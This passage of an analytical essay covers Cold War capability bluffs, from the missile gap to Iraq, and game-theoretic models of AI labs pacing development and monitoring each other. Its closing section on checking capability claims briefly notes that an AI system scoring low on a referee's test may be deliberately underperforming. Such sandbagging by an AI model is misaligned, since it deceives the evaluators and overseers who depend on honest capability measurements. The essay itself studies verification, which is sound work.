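| Later count | 4 | 91 |

Nobody had found an operational Soviet launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief complained in 1960 that his colleagues were overestimating the Soviet missile force because they dismissed this absence as insufficient evidence. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, argued that the Soviets were hiding their missiles in barns and monasteries.

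They disagreed about how likely a search was to find a large force if one existed, and Bayes' rule shows why this mattered. Suppose an analyst thinks a large force and a tiny one are equally likely, and that a search would find a large force, if there were one, 80 per cent of the time. When the search finds nothing, the probability of a large force falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If the analyst instead believes that the Soviets hide their missiles so well that the search would find a large force only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 47 per cent.

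Satellites ended most of the argument because they covered so much ground that a large hidden force became implausible. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, who recalled that this estimate gave the number as exactly four. The estimate's text contradicts this, and the figure of four comes from later analysis.

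### How much the bluff mattered

The United States had 42 ICBMs in mid-1961, ten times the Soviet number, and another 80 missiles on submarines. Its build-up had hardly begun. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended about 1,000 ICBMs by mid-1965, and a combined total of 1,887 ICBMs and submarine missiles by mid-1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. The copy in the National Security Archive, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), is dated 23 September 1961, two days after the new estimate.

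By then a belief in Soviet superiority could no longer explain the plans, because McNamara thought the Soviet Union had only 25 to 50 launchers. He wanted enough weapons to survive a surprise attack, strike back at Soviet forces and still threaten Soviet cities. He also wanted to ensure that the Soviet Union never seriously outnumbered the United States in ICBMs. He rejected the larger requests because they would cost about $10 billion more and destroy few extra targets.

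The bluff may have mattered more in the early years. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim that mass production had begun. But the ICBM test and Sputnik were real, and would have caused alarm without any boasting. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis to the surge in Soviet missile and space activity. It says the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, a conclusion the CIA had an obvious interest in reaching.

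Comparing the agencies' forecasts helps to separate the effect of the bluff from that of domestic politics. The agencies all heard the same boasts and had much the same evidence, so the boasts cannot explain why the Air Force forecast four times as many Soviet missiles for 1961 as the Army and Navy did. Budgets probably explain the difference, since a large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. All the forecasts were still far too high, and the bluff may account for some of this shared error. Some of it also came from an honest inference, since the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM and analysts assumed that they meant to deploy it widely.

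American secrecy also helped the bluff to last. President Eisenhower, who knew about the U-2 flights and had ordered an inquiry into the mistaken bomber forecasts, was much less worried than his critics. He did not tell Congress about the flights, and the senators who attacked him had heard mainly the Air Force's figures. The RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force, had also heard mainly those figures. Its strategists studied attacks by 150 missiles and thought this was cautious, unaware that other agencies forecast as few as 50.

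John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* found that Kennedy received a detailed intelligence briefing on it during the campaign. The intelligence agencies had not yet settled whether the gap existed, so the briefing does not show that he knew there was no gap.

### Which model the missile gap fits

In the bluffing game, a weak leader gains only if its rival gives way. Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, describe the Soviet claims as an attempt to gain political advantage by deceiving the West. The clearest test came when Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for a German peace treaty. They stood together and had made no concession when the deadline passed in 1959.

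The American response looks more like that of the close rival in the race with two breakthroughs, which works harder when it learns that the other side has succeeded, so a bluff only speeds it up. The United States already had ICBMs in development, and there was no final prize whose loss would have made further effort pointless.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue instead that the Americans took risks because they believed, without proof, that they were far behind, and that real evidence of a Soviet lead might have persuaded them to hold back. This seems unlikely. Many of the officials who wanted the build-up already believed the lead was large and feared that it would let the Soviet Union destroy American bombers on the ground, so proof would have strengthened their case.

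Khrushchev may also have wanted to discourage an American attack. His son recalled, in an interview published by the National Park Service, that the Soviet Union had only about six missiles and wanted to be able to retaliate. The United States did not attack, but nobody can tell whether it would have if it had known how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

Exposing the bluff did not make the rivalry safer. By October 1962, according to RussianSpaceWeb, the Soviet Union had six launch pads for its first ICBM and about 20 of a newer type. Placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba offered a quick way to make up for the shortage of ICBMs and threaten more American targets, though Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. The attempt brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

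### Sputnik as a real demonstration

Sputnik was a verifiable disclosure, since anyone with a suitable radio could hear it pass overhead. Each government already knew the other was planning a satellite, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that American officials had underestimated Soviet progress and that Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch he put pressure on Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. Its rocket exploded on the first attempt in December 1957, and an Army team used a different rocket to put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

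This is how a close rival should respond in Kocourek's model, where a leader in easy research does better to hide its first success. The Soviet Union had reasons to reveal its success anyway. It could hardly have hidden a satellite, and much of the prize was the admiration of other countries. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Khrushchev's son-in-law recalled that Khrushchev wanted to use such achievements to make his country a superpower like the United States.

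Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many the factories were making or whether soldiers could keep them ready to fire. Even so, the launch seemed to confirm Khrushchev's claims about missile production. A bluff is easier to believe when it exaggerates a success that everyone has seen, and a rival has to ask which parts of the claim the demonstration tested.

### The German bomb

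Germany kept its atomic work secret rather than boasting about it, but Allied scientists still feared a German bomb because they knew that Germany had excellent physicists and an early start. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the German leadership decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

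The Allies learned this more than two years later. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then Japan was the remaining enemy, and the project had a large staff and was close to success. It tested its first bomb in July. News that a rival has dropped out may therefore come too late to slow a race, even when fear of that rival started it.

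The Germans were also badly informed. When German physicists held in England heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe that the Americans could have built an atomic bomb. Germany had given up because it judged the project too slow to be worth the cost, not because it saw that a rival was ahead, which is why the laggard gives up in the patent races.

The Allied effort was not necessarily a mistake given what its leaders knew. It took about 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, a modest cost if there was a serious chance of facing a German bomb without having one. The *Bulletin* article accepts that the scientists were right to press for the project in 1942, but argues that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons. It adds that the project helped the Soviet Union, whose spies stole its secrets.

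### South Africa's hidden bombs

South Africa began its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly call the first a thermonuclear weapon. Thermonuclear weapons get much of their energy from fusing hydrogen, whereas South Africa's bombs relied only on splitting uranium, by the same simple method as the Hiroshima bomb. The programme was therefore much less advanced than their description suggests.

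South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was also less secret. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the discovery, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the test. After that, foreign governments knew roughly what South Africa was trying to do, but not how many bombs it had or when it completed them.

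South Africa planned to reveal its nuclear bombs if it came under serious threat. Officials would first tell Western governments privately, to seek their help, and might later announce the bombs publicly or test one. South Africa never needed the plan. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993.

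Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy helped South Africa avoid a race. Perhaps it did, but the neighbouring states had no nuclear programmes to accelerate, and the superpowers had no reason to race a country with six simple bombs. Sanctions or an attack were likelier dangers than a race, and secrecy may have helped protect South Africa from them.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hid parts of its weapons programmes from United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. It secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons in 1991 but kept poor records of this. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear work. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which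 searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Saddam Hussein wanted Iran, his main regional enemy, to think that he might still have weapons of mass destruction. He also wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, which required convincing it that he had none. Even his own generals were unsure, and several were shocked when he told them in late 2002 that they would have no such weapons to use against an invasion.

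Iraq's case partly fits deterrence by doubt, in which an unarmed state protects itself by leaving its rivals unsure. In that model, however, inspectors can establish for certain whether a state is armed. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002. They made hundreds of visits without finding stockpiles, but American officials took this as a sign of successful concealment. Some Strategic Air Command officers had reasoned the same way about Soviet missiles. A state that has hidden weapons before may be unable to prove that it has none, so ambiguity can be hard to abandon once it becomes dangerous.

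Doubt about weapons was only one cause of the 2003 Iraq war. Some American officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein in any case, and clear proof that he had no weapons of mass destruction might not have stopped them.

### Testing the historical table

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate their model of a technology race. They sort them by what the competitors knew and by the size of the gap between the laggard and a capable leader, and give the level of risk that the laggard took:

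| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the ICBM race |
| **Public information** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The pattern follows from the formulas for the one-shot race. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.9. With private information, a laggard at 0.8 thinks it will probably win and chooses a safety level of 0.53, while a laggard at 0.2 chooses only 0.13. With public information, the laggard at 0.8 sees that it is close to the leader and lowers its safety level to 0.10, while the laggard at 0.2 sees that it has little chance and raises its level to 0.50.

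The history matches this pattern less well than the table suggests. South Africa was far behind both superpowers in nuclear technology, so it does not belong in the column for small gaps. If it moves to the column for large gaps, the model predicts that it took high risks, but the table lists it as taking low ones.

The ICBM race can be classified as having a large gap only if the entry describes what many Americans believed. The real gap in ICBMs was small in 1957 and soon favoured the United States. Classifying by belief is reasonable, since people act on their beliefs, but every case should then be classified that way. The space race was also part of the same contest. The Soviet rocket that carried Sputnik was also the first ICBM, and both achievements alarmed the same American officials within a few months. Nobody can separate those officials' response to private information about missiles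 from their response to public information about satellites.

Of the four entries, the space race has the best support, because Sputnik plainly made a close rival hurry. But the model is about safety, and there is little evidence that the hurry endangered anyone beyond the launch site. Haste in the missile race killed the most people in the Soviet Union, where a new ICBM exploded on its pad in October 1960 while crews were repairing it with its tanks full. The explosion killed dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The Soviet Union was behind by then and its leaders knew it, so the accident is consistent with the prediction that laggards take less care.

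The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak example of laggards holding back because they can see a large gap. India and Pakistan could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were and built bombs anyway, because their main rivals were their neighbours. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as countries that chose not to race. But both ran secret uranium enrichment programmes that could have supplied material for bombs, and they joined the treaty only in the 1990s, after they had begun to trust each other. Treaty members also gain access to civilian nuclear technology and avoid sanctions, which could also explain their restraint.

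### Why successful bluffs are hard to find

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their four cases to illustrate a model they had already built, so the cases cannot test it. Testing it properly would require choosing races without regard to how they ended, then assessing the gap and the information in each before looking at the risks.

Even then, researchers would have to reconstruct beliefs from documents whose authors often had something to defend. Khrushchev credits himself in his memoirs with inventing the missile silo, and the Air Force's forecasts supported its budget. Intentions are even harder to reconstruct. In a study of Soviet deception, held by the Reagan Library, the analyst Michael Mihalka saw a consistent pattern of disguising the true strength of Soviet nuclear forces, but found little evidence directly linking Soviet deployments and statements to a programme of deception.

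The best-known bluffs are also a misleading sample, because bluffs usually become famous by failing. Suppose states bluff 20 times and succeed ten times. If historians uncover nine of the ten failures but only two of the ten successes, they will know of 11 bluffs and conclude that about 18 per cent succeed, rather than the true 50 per cent.

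## Hidden progress, late detection and mutual restraint

Rivals building a dangerous technology may both want to slow down, provided that the other does too, whereas in the missile race each side wanted to be ahead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why such rivals fail to coordinate. The answer depends largely on how quickly each rival can see what the other is doing.

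### A race that both firms can watch

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier, which is the technology of whichever firm is further ahead, risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster arrives. A constant hazard of 0.2 a year gives about an 18 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

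A firm that is level with its rival weighs the rate at which advancing raises its profit against the hazard, which threatens everything it has. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the firms reach a level at which the hazard equals the gain a firm would make by advancing while its rival stood still. Beyond this ceiling, a firm would stop even if its rival had already frozen. Either firm can therefore stop at the ceiling, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier never passes the ceiling in any equilibrium, and that it always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never advanced.

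In one of their examples, each firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and a firm that edges ahead of a level rival also gains market share at a rate of 0.5. The hazard at level t is 0.2 × exp(0.4t). The ceiling is the level where the hazard reaches 0.8, the sum of the two rates, which is about 3.5. The lower limit is about 1.9. But when both firms advance together, neither gains market share, so each benefits at a rate of only 0.3. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop at about 1.0. Perfect monitoring therefore limits the race, but at a higher level than both firms would prefer.

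*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether an AI race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Fudenberg and Koh's race starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a trust dilemma once it reaches the ceiling. From then on, the outcome depends on what the firms can observe.

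### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random lag. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has recently stopped. A firm that stops first gives up progress while its rival moves ahead, and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop. If the lag is long enough, each firm does better to keep racing.

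Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, λ the hazard and r the discount rate. In an example where the firms have already reached the ceiling and the hazard is constant, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium if the average detection lag is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, the critical lag is 15 units of time, although an unending race would bring disaster after one unit on average. At that lag, a firm that stops first has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will notice before disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because safety is worth so much more than the race. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the critical lag falls to 7. In this example, then, detection would have to be extremely slow to doom, by itself, two firms that are sure of each other's good sense.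 Even if the lag is longer than the critical value, stopping together immediately remains an equilibrium, but never stopping is also one.

With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, though perhaps not promptly. Each firm would prefer to stop second, because it can gain a small lead after its rival stops. But the detection lag limits this lead, and every moment of delay puts both firms at risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is small when detection is fast and shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

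### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will race on whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh include this doubt by letting each firm be either rational or "crazy", their term for a type that never stops. A firm knows its own type but only the probability that its rival is rational, which the model allows to be high or low. With the same numbers as before, these are the values of different outcomes to a rational firm, as multiples of its current profit per unit of time:

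| What happens | Average lag 2.5 | Average lag 1 | Average lag 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival stops now, and the firm races until it learns of this | 5.00 | 6.88 | 8.08 |
| The firm stops now, and its rival races until it learns of this | 2.86 | 4.68 | 6.27 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now, and its rival never does | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

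Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and expects a rational rival to stop now. Stopping now is worth 0.083 × 10 + 0.917 × 0.74, or about 1.51. The firm could instead keep racing until it has evidence that the rival has stopped. If that evidence arrives after an average lag of 2.5, racing on is worth 1.49, so the firm stops. If the average lag is 1, racing on is worth 1.65, so the firm keeps racing. Its rival reasons in the same way, so neither stops.

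Faster detection has reduced what a firm loses by checking before it stops, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which both firms stop without checking. With a lag of 1, stopping first is still not worthwhile, because it is worth 1.07 and racing until disaster is worth 1.18. With a lag of 0.5, stopping first is worth 1.20, and a rational firm will take that risk. At this level of trust, an early joint stop is possible when the average lag is longer than about 2.3, and one firm will stop first when it is shorter than about 0.56, but every equilibrium between those two values ends in disaster.

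Fudenberg and Koh accordingly divide trust into three zones. When the average lag is 2, for example, the zones are as follows:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or never stop, depending on what each expects |
| Above about 17% | Stop in most cases, because each would rather go first than race forever |

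In the top zone, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit. The limit is the square of the odds at the zone's lower boundary divided by the actual odds of facing a rational rival. If the chance of facing a rational rival is 50 per cent, the limit is about 4 per cent.

These firms need so little trust because the technology is so dangerous. If the hazard falls from 1 to 0.6, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless the chance that a rival is rational is at least 38 per cent. Shortening the detection lag from 2.5 to 1 removes the possibility of an early stop, though two firms in the middle zone might have raced anyway. Even so, the example shows that better monitoring does not always make restraint easier.

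### Pacing development to safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second model, allows less drastic restraint than stopping for good by letting each firm change speed whenever it likes. Full speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed g. Disaster can happen only while the frontier is ahead of what safety research has made safe. The firms are *pacing* when both advance at speed g, so that capability never gets ahead of safety.

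If two level firms start at the limit of what is safe, and the hazard beyond that limit is constant, the values of the two courses are

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Both firms prefer pacing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that, neither will pace for long, since either can secure the value of racing by racing. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing to the safe speed for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

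With α = 1, β = 0.5 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are hazards of 0.25 and 0.50. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, they fall to 0.10 and 0.20. Faster safety research makes the technology safer, and it also makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that paces gives up less speed.

Pacing also has to start early enough. With r = 0.6 and a hazard of 0.35, two equally advanced firms will keep racing if they are more than about 0.23 beyond the safe limit. They do so because they would have to pause for almost half a unit of time while safety research caught up, and would face the hazard throughout.

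### How long progress can stay hidden

A firm that paces needs to know that its rival is pacing too. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may see only older capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals learn of the capability when the firm deploys it, which is also when the capability starts to produce profits and risk.

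Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever after it sees a departure. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore gains L units of time before its rival responds, and by then it has a lead of (1 − g)L. With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

B(L) = (1 − x) / (r − α + βg + λ) + x / (r − α + β + λ)

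where x = exp(−(r − α + βg + λ)L). The first part covers the time before the rival responds and the second covers the race that follows. The critical lag, L\*, is the one at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

Their Proposition 4 gives three cases. For a constant hazard:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at every lag.
- If λ is from (1 − g)(α − β) up to (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium when L is no longer than L\*, and fails when it is longer.
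- If λ is (1 − g)α or more, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag.

In the running example, pacing is worth 1/0.35, or 2.86. At a hazard of 0.35, cheating is worth 5(1 − x) + 2.22x. This equals 2.86 when x is 0.771, and since x = exp(−0.2L), the critical lag is 1.30. The same calculation at other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Critical lag L\* | Cheat's lead when its rival responds | Lasting boost to the cheat's profit from that lead |
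|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 38% |
| 0.45 | 3.86 | 1.93 | 162% |

With time in years, these firms could hide their progress from each other for about 7, 16 and 46 months before restraint broke down.

Mutual restraint can survive longer secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats has less time to profit from its lead before a disaster. At a hazard of 0.30, a lead that raises profit by 16 per cent is enough to tempt a firm to cheat. At 0.45, the lead has to multiply its profit by about 2.6. At 0.50, a firm would gain nothing by cheating even if its rival never responded, so each firm paces without any threat.

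Secrecy can still do harm even when mutual restraint can survive it. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag, and it is deadlier when the hazard is high. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to in-house evaluators. In the model, though, a capability poses no danger until the firm deploys it. If internal use is also dangerous, a long lag gives a firm that breaks the agreement time to cause a disaster before outsiders find out.

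### When the time to respond shrinks

A fixed lag can become a bigger problem as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have stopped advancing AI capability while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The laggard starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the still-paused leader, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as it gets closer. If it resumed after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the capability gap would be the same.

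Gan then asks how much monitoring an agreement needs. With payoffs chosen purely for illustration, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A cheat that its rival catches in time ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay if the chance q of being caught satisfies

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 32 per cent. As the time for catching a cheat shrinks, the countries must spend more to keep q that high. At the start, the monitoring costs each country 0.86, well below the 1.5 that it gains from cooperating. After two years it would cost 1.80, so both would rather race. In this example the agreement can last until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring becomes half as expensive.

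A 32 per cent chance of detection is just enough to remove the temptation to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two thirds of the time. The deadline also assumes that losing the lead during the pause is decisive in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while its rival secretly overtook it would still reach the model's highest level of AI first.

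Gan's model also limits the idea that greater danger makes secrecy more tolerable. In the model, cheating is deterred by the threat of restarting the race. In one scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that catches a cheat would rather keep waiting, and the threat is not credible. It becomes credible only after 6.1 months of further safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. Cheating remains tempting in this scenario because strategic control is valuable enough, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model extreme danger removes the temptation, so no threat is needed.

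### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Pacing requires both sides to slow down by the same amount. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up the race in exchange for some of the leader's technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons.

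Two states do research that produces useful discoveries, any of which may be a decisive breakthrough. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the capability gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race starts again.

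The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first. Both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. But a laggard that is very close may refuse because it would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead may refuse because it has little to fear from a race.

In one calculation, each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive, after which the winner gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4. The pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one the laggard breaks it, and at three or more the leader does. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If the loser would lose only 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer cares enough about losing to give anything away. The high stakes that make a race dangerous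 can therefore also make the pact possible. This pattern depends on ordinary discoveries being valuable enough for even a distant laggard to keep researching. When they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a pact, and there is no race.

In some cases, sharing technology with the laggard can keep it out of the race when paying it to stay out would fail. If the leader pays, the gap keeps widening until the laggard can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

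The pact can also survive poor monitoring. A laggard that does research in secret still has to pay for the research, and an accident could expose it. Stafford and Trager find that cheating isn't worthwhile when the breakthrough is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one after a fixed number of periods. But an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the pact may collapse even though nobody cheated.

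Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and the rest, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the model's account of why the laggards signed. The effect on proliferation is less clear. Help that preserves a laggard's threat to develop weapons also makes it better able to carry out that threat. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of the same studies found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

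### Unequal rivals, disputed risks and a second frontier

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same abilities and mostly start level. When one is ahead, the pacing equilibrium requires it to hold back until the laggard has caught up, which it may be unwilling to do. In the running example, a leader at the safe limit will wait only if its lead is below about 0.30 when the hazard is 0.30, 0.64 when it is 0.35, and 1.72 when it is 0.45. If time is measured in years, a leader facing a hazard of 0.35 would race on rather than wait for a rival eight months behind.

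In Gan's model, if the laggard had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. Limiting what the laggard can copy gives the leader longer to respond. In the main example, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

Adding competitors makes restraint harder in some respects. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms if each immediately sees the others stop. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that laboratories have a stronger incentive to race when there are more of them, and that when one slows to the pace that would suit them all, the others slow only part of the way. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from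 a one-shot model, in which a firm's credible commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. Neither result implies that one firm's restraint will be enough.

The assumption that everyone knows the risk may matter most. Suppose the true hazard is 0.45, but one of two level firms believes it is 0.20. By the formulas above, that firm values racing at 3.33 and pacing at 2.86, so it races. Its rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the sceptical firm will still push the frontier forward, so the rival races too, however dangerous it thinks the technology is. A rational firm that doubts the danger therefore has the same effect as one of the "crazy" firms. Better monitoring of its progress would not change its mind, though evidence about the risk might.

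*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when both firms stop. If existing technology remains dangerous, stopping prevents only further increases in the hazard. A firm then stops when its gain from progress falls to

(rate at which the hazard is rising) / (r + hazard)

In the earlier market-share example, this cannot exceed 0.4, while the gain from progress is always 0.8, so the ceiling disappears and the firms race forever. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a uniformly higher hazard would then prolong the race, because firms already facing severe danger have little left to protect.

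Finally, both of their models assume that danger comes only from the frontier, so a laggard that repeats the leader's steps adds no risk of its own. Gan's simulations show how much this assumption can matter. A 24-month pause by both countries reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere. If the laggard still has to go through its own dangerous period of development, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent.

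### Revealing capability and revealing restraint

These results seem to conflict with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that public information can raise the risk of disaster in the one-shot race. In that race, rivals that learned they were close could respond only by taking less care, and neither could react later to what the other had done. Stafford and Trager argue that the harm also depends on each side knowing exactly how much it must do to win, which is unlikely while nobody knows how to reach the breakthrough.

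The two kinds of model also differ in what rivals learn about each other. In the one-shot race they learn how capable the other is, whereas an agreement to slow down requires them to see whether the other is still advancing. A firm could in principle prove that it had stopped a project without revealing how far the project had got, but in practice an inspection for new work will often expose the firm's current capability too. If the agreement later fails, rivals that have learned they are nearly level face the most dangerous version of the one-shot race. Rivals would therefore do better to agree on the terms of restraint, and on how each will respond to a breach, before they exchange details of their capabilities.

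## Checking capability claims, with AI developers as the current case

Rivals that agree to slow down have to check each other's progress, and a leader that wants others to believe its claims has to let someone check them. In both cases, evidence good enough to settle the question usually contains information the other side can use.

### What a check can establish

A laboratory can reveal that a capability exists, how large it is, or how the laboratory achieved it. News that the capability exists may encourage a rival that was unsure whether the research could work. A rival that learns the capability's size can judge the gap between itself and the laboratory. Revealing the method causes most of the spillover because it gives rivals technical help. A good check therefore reveals a capability's existence or size without revealing the method. For example, a referee could set a laboratory's system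 100 new problems and announce that it solved 90. Rivals would learn how well the system does on such problems, but not how the laboratory built it.

Proving that a capability reaches a certain level is much easier than proving that it goes no higher. A system that solves 90 problems must be able to solve them, but one that solves 40 may be weak or may be deliberately underperforming. A true claim of high capability is therefore easier to prove than the promise of restraint that agreements to slow down depend on.

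### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough about a state's arming to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they endanger the state. Sometimes no level of inspection does both.

An invented example shows how this happens. Let t, between 0 and 1, be how much inspectors see, and suppose it is also the chance that they catch a violation. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 to a state, cheating without detection 5, getting caught 1, and an arms race 2. Cheating does not pay if

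1 × t + 5(1 − t) ≤ 3, so t must be at least 0.5

Inspection also exposes secrets, at a cost of kt to the inspected state whether it cheats or not. The state signs only if

3 − kt ≥ 2, so t can be at most 1/k

If k is 1.5, any t between 0.5 and 0.67 is enough to deter cheating and still acceptable to the state. If k is 3, the state accepts nothing above 0.33, which is too little to deter cheating, so the arms race goes ahead even though both sides would prefer the agreement.

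Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. By their count, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, the security services that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated how the weapons were hidden also learned how he was protected.

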